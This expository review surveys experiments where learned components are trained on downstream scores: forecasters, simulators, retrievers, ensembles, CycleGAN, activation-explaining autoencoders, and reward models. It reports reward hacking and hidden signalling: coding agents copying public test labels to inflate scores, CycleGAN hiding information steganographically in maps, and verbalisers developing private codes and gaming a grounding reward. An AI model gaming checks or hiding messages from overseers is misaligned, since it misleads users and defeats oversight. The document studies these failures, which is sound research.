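Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) examined the forecasts themselves in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*. They trained networks to predict the next day's returns for the companies in two American share indices, the Dow 30 and the S&P 100, from the previous 60 days. A planner then chose a portfolio by weighing predicted return against risk. The training loss mixed squared error and regret, with the weight on regret varied from 0 to 1.

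As the weight on regret increased, regret on the test data fell and squared error rose. Forecasts became too high for shares that the planner bought and too low for those it left out. After training on squared error alone, the errors for the most and least heavily held shares fluctuated around zero, but after training on regret alone, they stayed on opposite sides of zero throughout the test period.

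Training forecasts on regret made the portfolios as concentrated as the rules allowed. When no share could make up more than a fifth of the portfolio, these forecasts always led to portfolios of five shares. Raising the aversion to risk fiftyfold didn't change that number, so it did little to spread the investment. Forecasts trained on squared error led to 6.1 shares on average at the lowest aversion to risk and 7.5 at the highest.

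Lee and colleagues explain the bias by how regret weighs errors. If the planner has no limits on its holdings, the update to the forecasts is proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ − μ̂),

where μ and μ̂ are the true and predicted returns and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how far each share's return varies and how closely the shares move together. Take two shares with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If both forecasts are too low by 1, the formula gives 0.56 for each. If one is too low by 1 and the other too high by 1, it gives 5 and −5. An error in the difference between two similar shares counts nine times as much as an error they have in common, because the difference determines which one to buy.

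That explains the attention to differences but not a lasting bias, since the update is zero whenever the forecasts are right. The limits on the holdings are a more likely cause. Once a share has reached its maximum weight, raising its forecast further doesn't change the holdings, so training on regret doesn't correct an exaggerated forecast. Forecaster B's predictions of 5 and 20 minutes went uncorrected for the same reason. The paper calls the biases "features, not flaws", which is fair if the forecasts are used only by this planner with these limits.

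The study measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides return by its volatility. Across the two indices and four levels of risk aversion, one of the mixed losses had the highest ratio in six of eight settings, and regret alone did in the other two. But the best weight was unstable, and an investor would have had to choose it before seeing these results. For the S&P 100 at the lowest risk aversion, the ratio was 0.73 with squared error, 0.51 and 0.39 with regret weights of 0.5 and 0.75, and 1.18 with regret alone.

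PEAR's test on S&P 100 shares has a similar weakness. Annual returns averaged 59% with PEAR and 38% with squared error. But regret was 85% of the best possible result with PEAR and 91% with squared error, a difference smaller than the variation between PEAR's runs. Nearly all the regret comes from price movements that no forecaster could predict. The five runs covered the same stretch of market history and differed only in their random starting points, so they are weak evidence of how either method would do in other years.

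### Simulators that feed on their own output

A fluid or climate simulator computes each small time step from the result of the previous one. On a coarse grid it misses small eddies, so researchers train a network to add a correction at every step. They can train it *offline*, on stored pairs of coarse states and corrections computed from a finer simulation. Or they can train it *coupled*, by running the simulator and the network together for several steps and comparing the result with the finer simulation.

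Learned corrections with equal single-step errors can have very different effects over many steps. Suppose each step should multiply a disturbance by 0.98, but one correction multiplies it by 1.01 and another by 0.95. Both are off by 0.03, so offline training on single-step squared error penalizes them equally. After 500 steps, the first has made the disturbance about 145 times its original size, while the second has only made it vanish slightly too soon.

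Coupled training can distinguish the two corrections if it runs for enough steps. After 50 steps, the disturbance should have shrunk to 0.36 of its original size. It is 1.64 times its original size with the first correction and 0.08 times with the second, so the first has about 20 times the squared error. The gradient passes back through all 50 steps by the chain rule, and it grows along with the disturbance. For the first correction, the sensitivity of the final state to the multiplier is about 81 after 50 steps and about 72,000 after 500, which makes very long training runs hard to control.

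*Solver-in-the-Loop* (Um, Brand and colleagues, 2020) compared three training approaches on several fluid problems. One network learned from stored, uncorrected states. Another learned from states that the researchers had corrected in advance to imitate those it would meet in use. The third ran with the solver during training and received gradients through it. This network was the most accurate, and its simulations remained stable for several hundred steps.

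Their explanation is that the coupled network trains on states produced by its own earlier corrections. Part of the gain therefore comes from the training data, since an offline network never trains on the states its own errors create. The states corrected in advance provide some of that benefit without any gradient through the solver. The coupled network's remaining advantage can come both from training data that better match its actual inputs and from a loss that distinguishes growing errors from fading ones.

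*A Posteriori Learning for Quasi-Geostrophic Turbulence Parametrization* (Frezat, Le Sommer and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison for a simplified model of large-scale flow in the ocean and atmosphere. Backscatter, in which small eddies return energy to larger ones, was the difficult part because a correction that returns slightly too much energy can make the simulation diverge. Corrections trained offline tended to be unstable inside the simulator. Those trained through the simulator were more stable with the same amount of computation, and they also worked better in flow configurations they hadn't been trained on.

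That last result is the opposite of what happened with SPO+ on new trips. A plausible reason is that the simulator's score depends on the whole flow at every step, so most errors affect it, while a route's score depends on only a few roads. Training on a system score should transfer better when the score depends on most of the component's output.

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) applied coupled training to a global atmospheric model, NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for large-scale air movement with a network for processes such as clouds and rain. The developers first trained it on six-hour forecasts and gradually extended these to five days, which avoids sending gradients through long runs while the network is still poor. The model could produce realistic climate simulations over decades, but some of those runs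 became unstable, so five days of coupled training did not guarantee long-term stability. NeuralGCM is also weaker evidence about the choice of training signal than the two smaller studies, because it differs from earlier climate models in many ways besides how its network was trained.

### Retrievers trained on the reader's answers

Few retrieval experiments change only the training signal. Many systems that train the retriever on answers also give it new data or train the language model. *Atlas*, by Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), did both. One of its training losses rewarded the retriever for giving higher ranks to passages that raised the probability the language model assigned to the correct answer. The language model was also learning to use the passages, so the final accuracy doesn't show how much the retriever's new signal contributed.

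Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) kept the language model fixed in *REPLUG*, which makes the retriever's contribution easier to see. For each query, the retriever fetches a set of passages, and the language model reads them one at a time. Each passage gets a target share proportional to exp(p/β), where p is the probability the model gives the correct text after reading that passage, and the constant β sets how strongly the best passages dominate. With β = 0.1, passages with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 get shares of 87%, 12% and 2%. Training then moves the probabilities the retriever assigns to the passages towards these shares.

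Training the retriever on the language model's probabilities produced a small gain. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI's Codex model answered 68.3% correctly without retrieval, 71.4% with the original retriever and 71.8% with the retrained one. The retraining therefore added 0.4 points to the 3.1 gained from retrieval, and the extra training text could explain part of that 0.4. The original retriever had learned from unlabelled text, so the comparison doesn't show whether the language model's signal is better than human relevance labels.

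The scores for this training came from another, smaller model, GPT-3 Curie. Some of what helps one language model evidently helps another, at least when both come from the same developer. In the LLM-specific utility experiments described earlier, however, passages chosen for one model worked less well for another, and human-marked evidence was often second best for all of them. Human labels thus resemble squared error on the grid, where the forecaster trained with it was never the best on the training trip but held up when the trip changed.

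Those experiments selected passages for a model without training a retriever. Salemi's comparison of relevance labels with answer quality measured only how well the labels agreed with the final score. Both are good evidence of target mismatch in relevance labels. But they give only an upper estimate of the gain from training, because a retriever has to predict a passage's usefulness without seeing the answer.

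Scoring passages one at a time also leaves some mismatch. Suppose a question asks for the population of the town where a scientist was born. One passage names the town and another gives its population. Neither may raise the probability of the answer much by itself, so both get low scores, although together they answer the question. Two copies of the same useful passage would both get high scores, although the second adds nothing. Scoring the whole set of passages would correct both errors, but there are 15,504 ways to choose five passages from 20 candidates, far too many for the language model to process for every query.

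## Experiments in which components learned to suit their partners

When a forecaster trains against a fixed route planner, only the forecaster changes. But when two learned components train together on a joint score, they can adapt to each other's peculiarities, and the score may improve even though one or both components don't do the job their designers intended. Researchers have found this in ensembles, image translators and tools that explain language models.

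### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, called learners. Engineers can train each learner separately on the labels, or train all of them together on the error of their average. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that joint training gives worse ensembles, even though the average is what people will use. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.10% of test images correctly after independent training and 62.74% after joint training. Independent training also did better in seven other ensembles, by between 4 and 14 percentage points.

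Their explanation starts from an identity:

diversity = mean loss of the individual learners − loss of the ensemble.

With squared error, diversity is the average squared distance between the learners' predictions and the mean prediction. Joint training can reduce the ensemble's loss by making the learners more accurate or by making them disagree more.

Suppose the true value is 1 and two learners predict 11 and −9. Their average is 1, so the ensemble's loss is zero. Each learner is off by 10, so the mean individual loss and the diversity are both 100. Joint training gives this pair the same perfect score as a pair that both predict 1. Jeffares and colleagues use the term *learner collusion* for cases like this, where the learners shift their predictions in opposite directions and the shifts cancel out. The disagreement is useless because it doesn't come from the learners picking up different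 patterns in the data.

The shifts also have to cancel on new data. If the first learner's error on a fresh case is 9 instead of 10, the average is off by 0.5. If the two errors were +0.1 and −0.1, the same 10% change would move the average by only 0.005.

To see when collusion begins, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles on β times the ensemble's loss plus (1 − β) times the mean individual loss. Training is independent at β = 0 and joint at β = 1. If two learners have errors of +c and −c, the combined loss is (1 − β)c². At β = 0.9, errors of ±10 still give a loss of 10, so training removes them. At β = 1, the same errors give a loss of zero. Above 1, the loss falls without limit as c grows, and the researchers prove that this happens for a very broad class of losses.

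Experiments on four sets of tabular data followed this pattern. Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and rose steeply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. At β = 1, about half of the diversity disappeared when the researchers subtracted a constant from each learner's predictions, choosing the constants so that the average prediction stayed the same. Randomly removing some learners after training also hurt performance much more near β = 1 than elsewhere, as expected if the learners' errors had been offsetting each other.

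On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, joint training also produced a much larger generalisation gap than independent training. The jointly trained ensembles reduced their training loss more slowly too, so some of the lost accuracy may come from harder optimisation instead of overfitting.

Collusion wasn't always harmful. On one of the tabular data sets, test error hardly changed, apparently because a single input contained almost all the useful information, so real diversity could not help. In ensembles of small convolutional networks, intermediate values of β gave the lowest test loss. Some weight on the ensemble's loss can therefore help, as long as each learner is still trained to match the labels itself.

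Jeffares and colleagues also tried leaving out a random subset of learners in each training step, so the others couldn't depend on them. This reduced collusion, but each learner trained on less data and became weaker, and the ensemble was no better overall.

An ensemble is easy to repair because every learner has the same task, and the whole system's labels also work for each learner. A retriever and a language model have different tasks, so engineers who want to keep the retriever doing its own task need separate labels for it.

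### A signal hidden in a map

In CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, parts with different tasks adapted to each other. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, without matching the maps to the photographs. One network turned photographs into maps, and another did the reverse. Two more networks learned to tell real images from generated ones, which pushed the translators towards realistic output.

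Training for realism alone would have allowed any plausible map for any photograph. The loss therefore also compared each photograph with the result of turning it into a map and back. An accurate reconstruction was expected to require a map that showed what was in the photograph.

An ordinary map does not contain enough information to recreate the original photograph, since it leaves out roof colours and individual trees. Yet the returned photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, the second network reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as plain grey. The first network had encoded the missing details in faint variations between nearby pixels of the map.

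Chu and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to the maps. Fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which people can't see, changed the returned photograph almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied over wider patches had little effect. The second network therefore relied mainly on the faint pattern and much less on the visible map.

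Both networks had adapted to passing information this way. The researchers showed that for virtually any map, they could find an invisible change that made the second network produce a photograph of their choice. The required change shrank as training continued, so the second network was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals while the first was learning to produce them.

A nearly perfect round trip was no evidence that the visible map was right. The maps still looked realistic, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would have been more accurate without the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues warn that other losses computed through a chain of networks may have the same weakness. They suggest giving the map a spare channel for leftover details, so that the first network could put them there instead of hiding them in the picture.

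### Explaining activations in words

Natural-language autoencoders similarly convert a language model's *activations* to text and back. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing a passage, and people can't read them directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the *verbaliser*, to describe an activation in words. A second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the developers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

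The joint loss is the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients can't pass through the sampled text to the verbaliser, so it learns from scored trials instead, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward. Both models first learn from summaries of passages written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this preparation, the reconstructions typically account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and joint training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

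Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. They rely on the initial training, and a penalty for moving away from it, to keep the explanations intelligible. To look for hidden codes, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes reduced the quality of the reconstructions only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. They conclude there is little evidence of hidden codes.

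However, the explanations contained many false claims, and the rate of these stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme of a passage were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words.

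The explanations can be valuable when used this way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. On tests where the researchers knew what information an activation should contain, explanations became more informative as training continued, though one gain was only from 83% to 86%. The reconstruction score thus appears to be a reasonable guide to whether an explanation has the right theme, but a poor one to whether its details are true.

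### Checking one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how little the reconstruction score depends on details, using a publicly released verbaliser and reconstructor for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. A separate model replaced one specific claim in an explanation with a false alternative, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the edited text. A claim counted as *grounded* if the edit lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded.

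The 2% is a lower bound because the method misses some claims that matter. In one check, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. One editing model often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold, so Dingeto used another model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

Paraphrasing whole explanations lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking their content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor evidently depends on the gist of the passage but not on most of the facts. Many of those facts were probably missing from the activation, since simple decoders could recover very few of them, but the score did not penalise the verbaliser for including them.

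Dingeto then tried rewarding the verbaliser directly for grounded statements. The reward went up, but an independent audit of individual claims found no improvement. The verbaliser had learned a new way to game this more specific proxy, by merging and rearranging its sentences to change the units that the reward counted.

### Private codes and an independent evaluator

Real activations don't come with a list of what they contain, so Dingeto also built a sandbox of small models that read stories made from templates. Each story has five details, three before the point where the verbaliser reads the activation and two after it. The table shows one explanation from a standard training run, which scored 0.94. The last column shows how much the score fell when the stated detail was changed.

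| Detail | In the story | In the explanation | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (not yet read) | juggling | painting | 0.14 |
| Ending (not yet read) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Three of the false details affected the reconstruction more than the one correct detail, which had almost no effect. In this pair of models, "market", "mirror" and "painting" carried information that the reconstructor had learned to use, whatever the words normally mean. "Painting" can't be a mistaken report of the story, because the model hadn't reached the activity yet. Dingeto calls such wording a *private code* and found codes in all five standard runs.

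Paraphrasing would not expose a code like this, because an explanation that mentions a market still mentions one after rewording or translation into French. The tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are therefore better evidence against codes in phrasing or layout than against codes made of false statements. Dingeto's audit of the Qwen pair partly fills this gap. Few specific claims affected the pair's reconstructions, so codes made of false statements probably contribute little to its score, although the test's low sensitivity leaves some doubt.

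A more direct check is to replace the reconstructor with an *independent evaluator*, a second reconstructor that has never trained on the verbaliser's output. With this evaluator, the share of grounded claims about the details that carried codes fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Most true claims that had been grounded remained so, whereas a reconstructor that was simply worse would have lost both kinds. The result was almost the same with an evaluator trained on descriptions that used different sentence patterns and a different order, so the codes didn't depend on a shared template.

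This check is easy in the sandbox because correct descriptions are available for training the second reconstructor. For a real model, engineers would have to train it on other text, such as summaries of the passages, and it might then miss some of the same things the verbaliser misses.

### Putting a fixed target back

Dingeto proposes changing the model that people want to explain. In RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors, small linear predictors read the model's activations during training and try to recover chosen facts. Examples are the place in a story or whether certain words occurred recently. The model then trains on

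language-modelling loss + w × loss of the predictors,

where w sets how much the second part counts. The chosen facts are a fixed target, and the predictors read the activation itself, so there is no text between them in which a code could develop. The model and the predictors could still co-adapt. All the reported results therefore come from *probes*, which are new predictors fitted separately.

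In the sandbox, probes recovered all the chosen facts in all five runs, and newly trained verbalisers stated them correctly almost every time. No private codes appeared. For the story about Mia, the explanation now mentioned the forest and the compass, and changing either lowered the score by about 0.3. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

The results were weaker with Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to keep a record of which had appeared recently. In 97% to 99% of cases, a probe ranked words that had appeared above words that hadn't, compared with 77% to 80% without RECAP. But only about 45% of the words in the verbaliser's explanations had appeared, up from 6% without RECAP. That is still too low to trust an explanation by itself. False wording that affected the reconstruction became only somewhat less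 common.

The paper therefore recommends using the probe to check what the verbaliser writes. In one test, an adversary replaced a true word in each explanation with the false word that did the least damage to the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would have received. The probe still ranked true claims above the chosen false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% of the time without it, no better than chance.

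RECAP protects only the facts that the developer chooses. For words just outside the chosen list, the probe did no better than one fitted to an ordinary model. The target also needs careful design. With 512 mostly rare words, the first version of the predictors achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent", and a fresh probe could recover no extra information. Giving equal weight to present and absent words solved this, but language modelling suffered much more with 512 words than with 64.

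When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the predictors, most of the improvement also disappeared within 250 steps, though applying the predictors' loss at every tenth step preserved much of it. Developers can't add RECAP to a finished model without training it further. Even if a probe can read a fact, that fact may not affect the model's behaviour. The experiments used small models, often with a single run, so it's unclear how well the method would work on models as large as Claude.

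### Sparse autoencoders trained on the final output

Another way to interpret activations is a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to something a person can recognise. They normally train the autoencoder to reproduce stored activations, which are a fixed target, with a penalty for using many entries at once.

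Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) based the loss on the model's final output instead in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They inserted the reconstructed activation into GPT-2 small, an early language model, and ran the remaining layers. The loss measured how far the resulting next-word probabilities were from the original ones. The new autoencoders needed fewer entries, both at a time and in total, for the same effect on the model's performance, and the researchers found no loss of interpretability. As with the terrain maps, squared error gives parts that hardly affect the result as much weight as the important ones.

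However, a reconstruction can preserve the model's output while changing the calculation that produces it. Suppose later layers compute two numbers, 3 and 5, and their sum determines the next word. A reconstruction that turns them into 1 and 7 would get a perfect score, but it would mislead anyone trying to learn how the model reached its answer. Braun and colleagues therefore added a loss that penalises changes to the activations of later layers. Autoencoders trained with both losses kept the advantage in sparsity and followed the original computation more closely.

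GPT-2 stays frozen, so it can't adapt to the autoencoder as CycleGAN's second network adapted to the first, and the two can't learn a shared code. The autoencoder can still exploit errors that the frozen layers happen to tolerate, which is why the loss on later layers is useful.

Running the rest of the model at every training step takes a lot of compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on stored activations first and added the output loss only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. Inserting an autoencoder normally makes the language model's predictions worse, and this short final stage reduced the damage by 20% to 50%. On separate interpretability tests, the autoencoders improved on some and got worse on others, so better reconstruction of the model's output did not reliably indicate a more useful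 autoencoder.

### Coding agents and the public score

A system can adapt to a score without any change to its parameters. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, language models that write and run programs. The agents had to build a predictor and improve its score on a public test set over several rounds. Their workspace contained the labels for that set, while a private test set stayed hidden. Between rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a higher one.

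In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each attempted a classification task based on census records five times. Public accuracy reached 100% in all ten runs, but average private accuracy was about 81%. Every run contained code that used the public labels as a shortcut. GPT-5.4 first did this after 1.4 rounds on average and Claude Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

The main study covered 34 tasks with tables, text or images, and 13 agents that attempted each task three times. The researchers counted exploitation in 403 of 1,326 runs (their conclusion gives 462). It occurred in every task and with every agent except one version of Llama. In about half of the rounds with exploitation, the agent copied the public labels into its predictions, and in almost half it trained the predictor on them. GPT-5.4 classified the rounds and agreed with human reviewers in 92% of those they checked. Most of its errors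 were missed cases, so the true count may be higher.

The public score is hackable because a script that copies the labels beats a predictor that works better on new data. Agents with better private scores exploited the public labels more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. Switching to a more capable agent therefore may not solve the problem.

In a smaller experiment with four agents and three tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the way the user asked made a large difference. Under mild encouragement, exploitation began around round 20 on average. Under insistent demands for a higher score, it began around round 4, and the predictors did much worse on private data. Under abusive messages, it began later than that, around round 12, but the private results were no better. Each average comes from only 12 runs, so the figures are uncertain.

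Some of this behaviour may be due to unclear instructions, because the ordinary prompt didn't forbid training on the public labels. Adding a rule against using them for training, tuning or prediction cut the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3%, or one run in 12. A softer reminder to treat the labels as a held-out test set reduced it only to 75%. In one run with that reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels of an image task but copied them into its answers. It scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.01 on the private one.

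## Experiments on whether accurate reward models train good policies

Several research groups have tested whether reward models that agree more closely with stored labels make the whole system better, a question that also applies to forecasters. They trained policies on reward models of known preference accuracy and compared the results.

### What the preference labels teach

Developers usually fit a reward model R by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the person's actual choice:

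loss = −log σ(R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer)).

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower, it is 2.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap (the preferred answer's score minus the other's) has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88 in these cases, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave it unchanged.

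Preference accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores two answers. A model that always scores the preferred answer 0.01 higher has 100% accuracy, but its loss is 0.69, hardly better than guessing. A model that scores the preferred answer 3 points higher in 90% of pairs and 3 points lower in the rest is less accurate, but its loss is only 0.35.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for later experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the proxies and measured the results with the gold model.

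They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- picking the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy's score keeps rising. They peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

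With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 148 answers. With 1,280 answers, d is 2.48 and the gain falls to 0.94. Larger proxies had higher and later peaks. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked much like stopping early.

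The original experiments trained each proxy once. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi repeated the cycle of collecting labels, retraining the reward model and training the policy. Both overoptimisation and the gains from each round tended to shrink over successive rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. These results are encouraging for developers who can collect new labels. But a gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when human raters keep missing the same fault.

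### Ten reward models with flipped labels

A turning point is visible only after training, but a developer would like to predict the outcome from the reward model alone. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts that outcome. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 100,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served as the gold model, with the other nine as its proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

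The starting policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers optimised it either by picking the best of 1,280 answers or by using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits the size of each policy update. They measured success by dividing the gain in gold score from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the gold model. For example, if training on the proxy raises the gold score by 1.5 points and training on the gold model raises it by 2, the result is 75%.

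The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which understates it, but equally accurate reward models did produce policies of quite different quality. Accuracy was also an unreliable way to pick the best reward model. For PPO, the policy from the most accurate reward model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, close to the 0.5 it would have had if it had always come second.

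Accuracy is probably less helpful for choosing between two good reward models than these correlations suggest, because the researchers flipped labels to create large differences in quality. When they varied the training data instead, the reward models were more alike and the correlation was much lower. PPO's randomness may also account for some of the scatter. An appendix reports a rank correlation of 0.48, not 0.61, for what appears to be the same PPO setting.

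The gold model probably also shares some mistakes with its proxies, because all ten began as the same model and learned from largely the same pairs. If they all overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will get a higher gold score too, and the padding will look like an improvement in the experiment.

#### Which test pairs predict best

The correlation depended more on the quality of the answers in the test pairs than on which model wrote them. Using answers from the policy's own starting model raised the rank correlation slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but lowered it to 0.64 for best-of-n. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined an excellent answer with a middling one, presumably because PPO moves the policy towards answers that the gold model ranks highly. For best-of-n, pairing a middling answer with a poor one worked better.

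The subject of the prompts used to measure accuracy could also matter. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, while accuracy on programming prompts had a correlation of only 0.24. With PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even for mathematics prompts.

#### Why equal accuracy can hide different errors

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should imply if a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, as in the earlier example of choosing among 100 retrievers. They computed the relationship numerically, but it simplifies to

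real share of the measured gain = cos²(π(1 − A)),

where A is the accuracy as a fraction. At 75% accuracy, half of the gain in the proxy's score would be real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% would be. More optimisation would never lower the gold score.

The experiments only partly fit this. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, its score hardly fell as the number of answers grew. When it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, its score fell noticeably with almost every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. The errors must therefore have depended on the kind of answer, and an average over test pairs is a poor measure of how good the highest-scoring answers are.

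### A benchmark checked against human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, avoided the problem of related graders by having people judge the finished policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine public reward models each picked which answers to prefer. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the chosen and rejected answers without scoring any new ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

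The benchmark contains 16,038 pairs with human preferences from the same website, and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers whose correctness can be checked. The table compares accuracy on the harder prompts in the human-preference set with the ratings of the trained policies. The starting model had a rating of 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Rating of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
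| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |

These figures have a correlation of about 0.71. The two most accurate reward models trained the two best policies, but below them the two rankings match much less closely. OffsetBias was 3 points less accurate than Skywork's Llama model but trained a better policy, and the policies' confidence intervals do not overlap. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly lower than the model they started from. The differences are modest overall, since a lead of 44 points on the usual Arena scale means winning about 56% of votes.

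Across the whole human-preference set, accuracy predicted the ratings better than any other measure that Frick and colleagues tried. A measure of how well a reward model ranks whole language models, instead of pairs of answers, had almost no correlation with the ratings. The correlation for accuracy was highest, at 0.80, when a reward model's weakest categories of prompt counted most toward its score. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. But with only nine reward models, a 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the researchers found the best weighting after seeing the results.

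This test may favor accuracy because voters on the same website supplied both the test pairs and the final ratings. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, such as length and formatting, the correlations with human-preference accuracy fell slightly, but those with correctness did not change. DPO is also a mild test of a reward model because the policy learns from a fixed set of its starting model's answers, so it cannot search for new answers that the reward model overrates.

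### Accurate rewards that are too close together

Even a reward model without errors can train a policy badly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores for a policy's own answers to a prompt.

Suppose a policy writes one of two answers, the better one with probability p, and training adjusts the log-odds of p. The gradient of the expected reward is then

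p(1 − p) × (reward of the better answer − reward of the worse one).

When p is one half, a reward gap of 1 gives a gradient of 0.25, and a gap of 0.01 gives 0.0025. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but training with the second starts 100 times more slowly at the same learning rate.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in V makes this minimum time ten times as long. When V is small, the gradient starts small and cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

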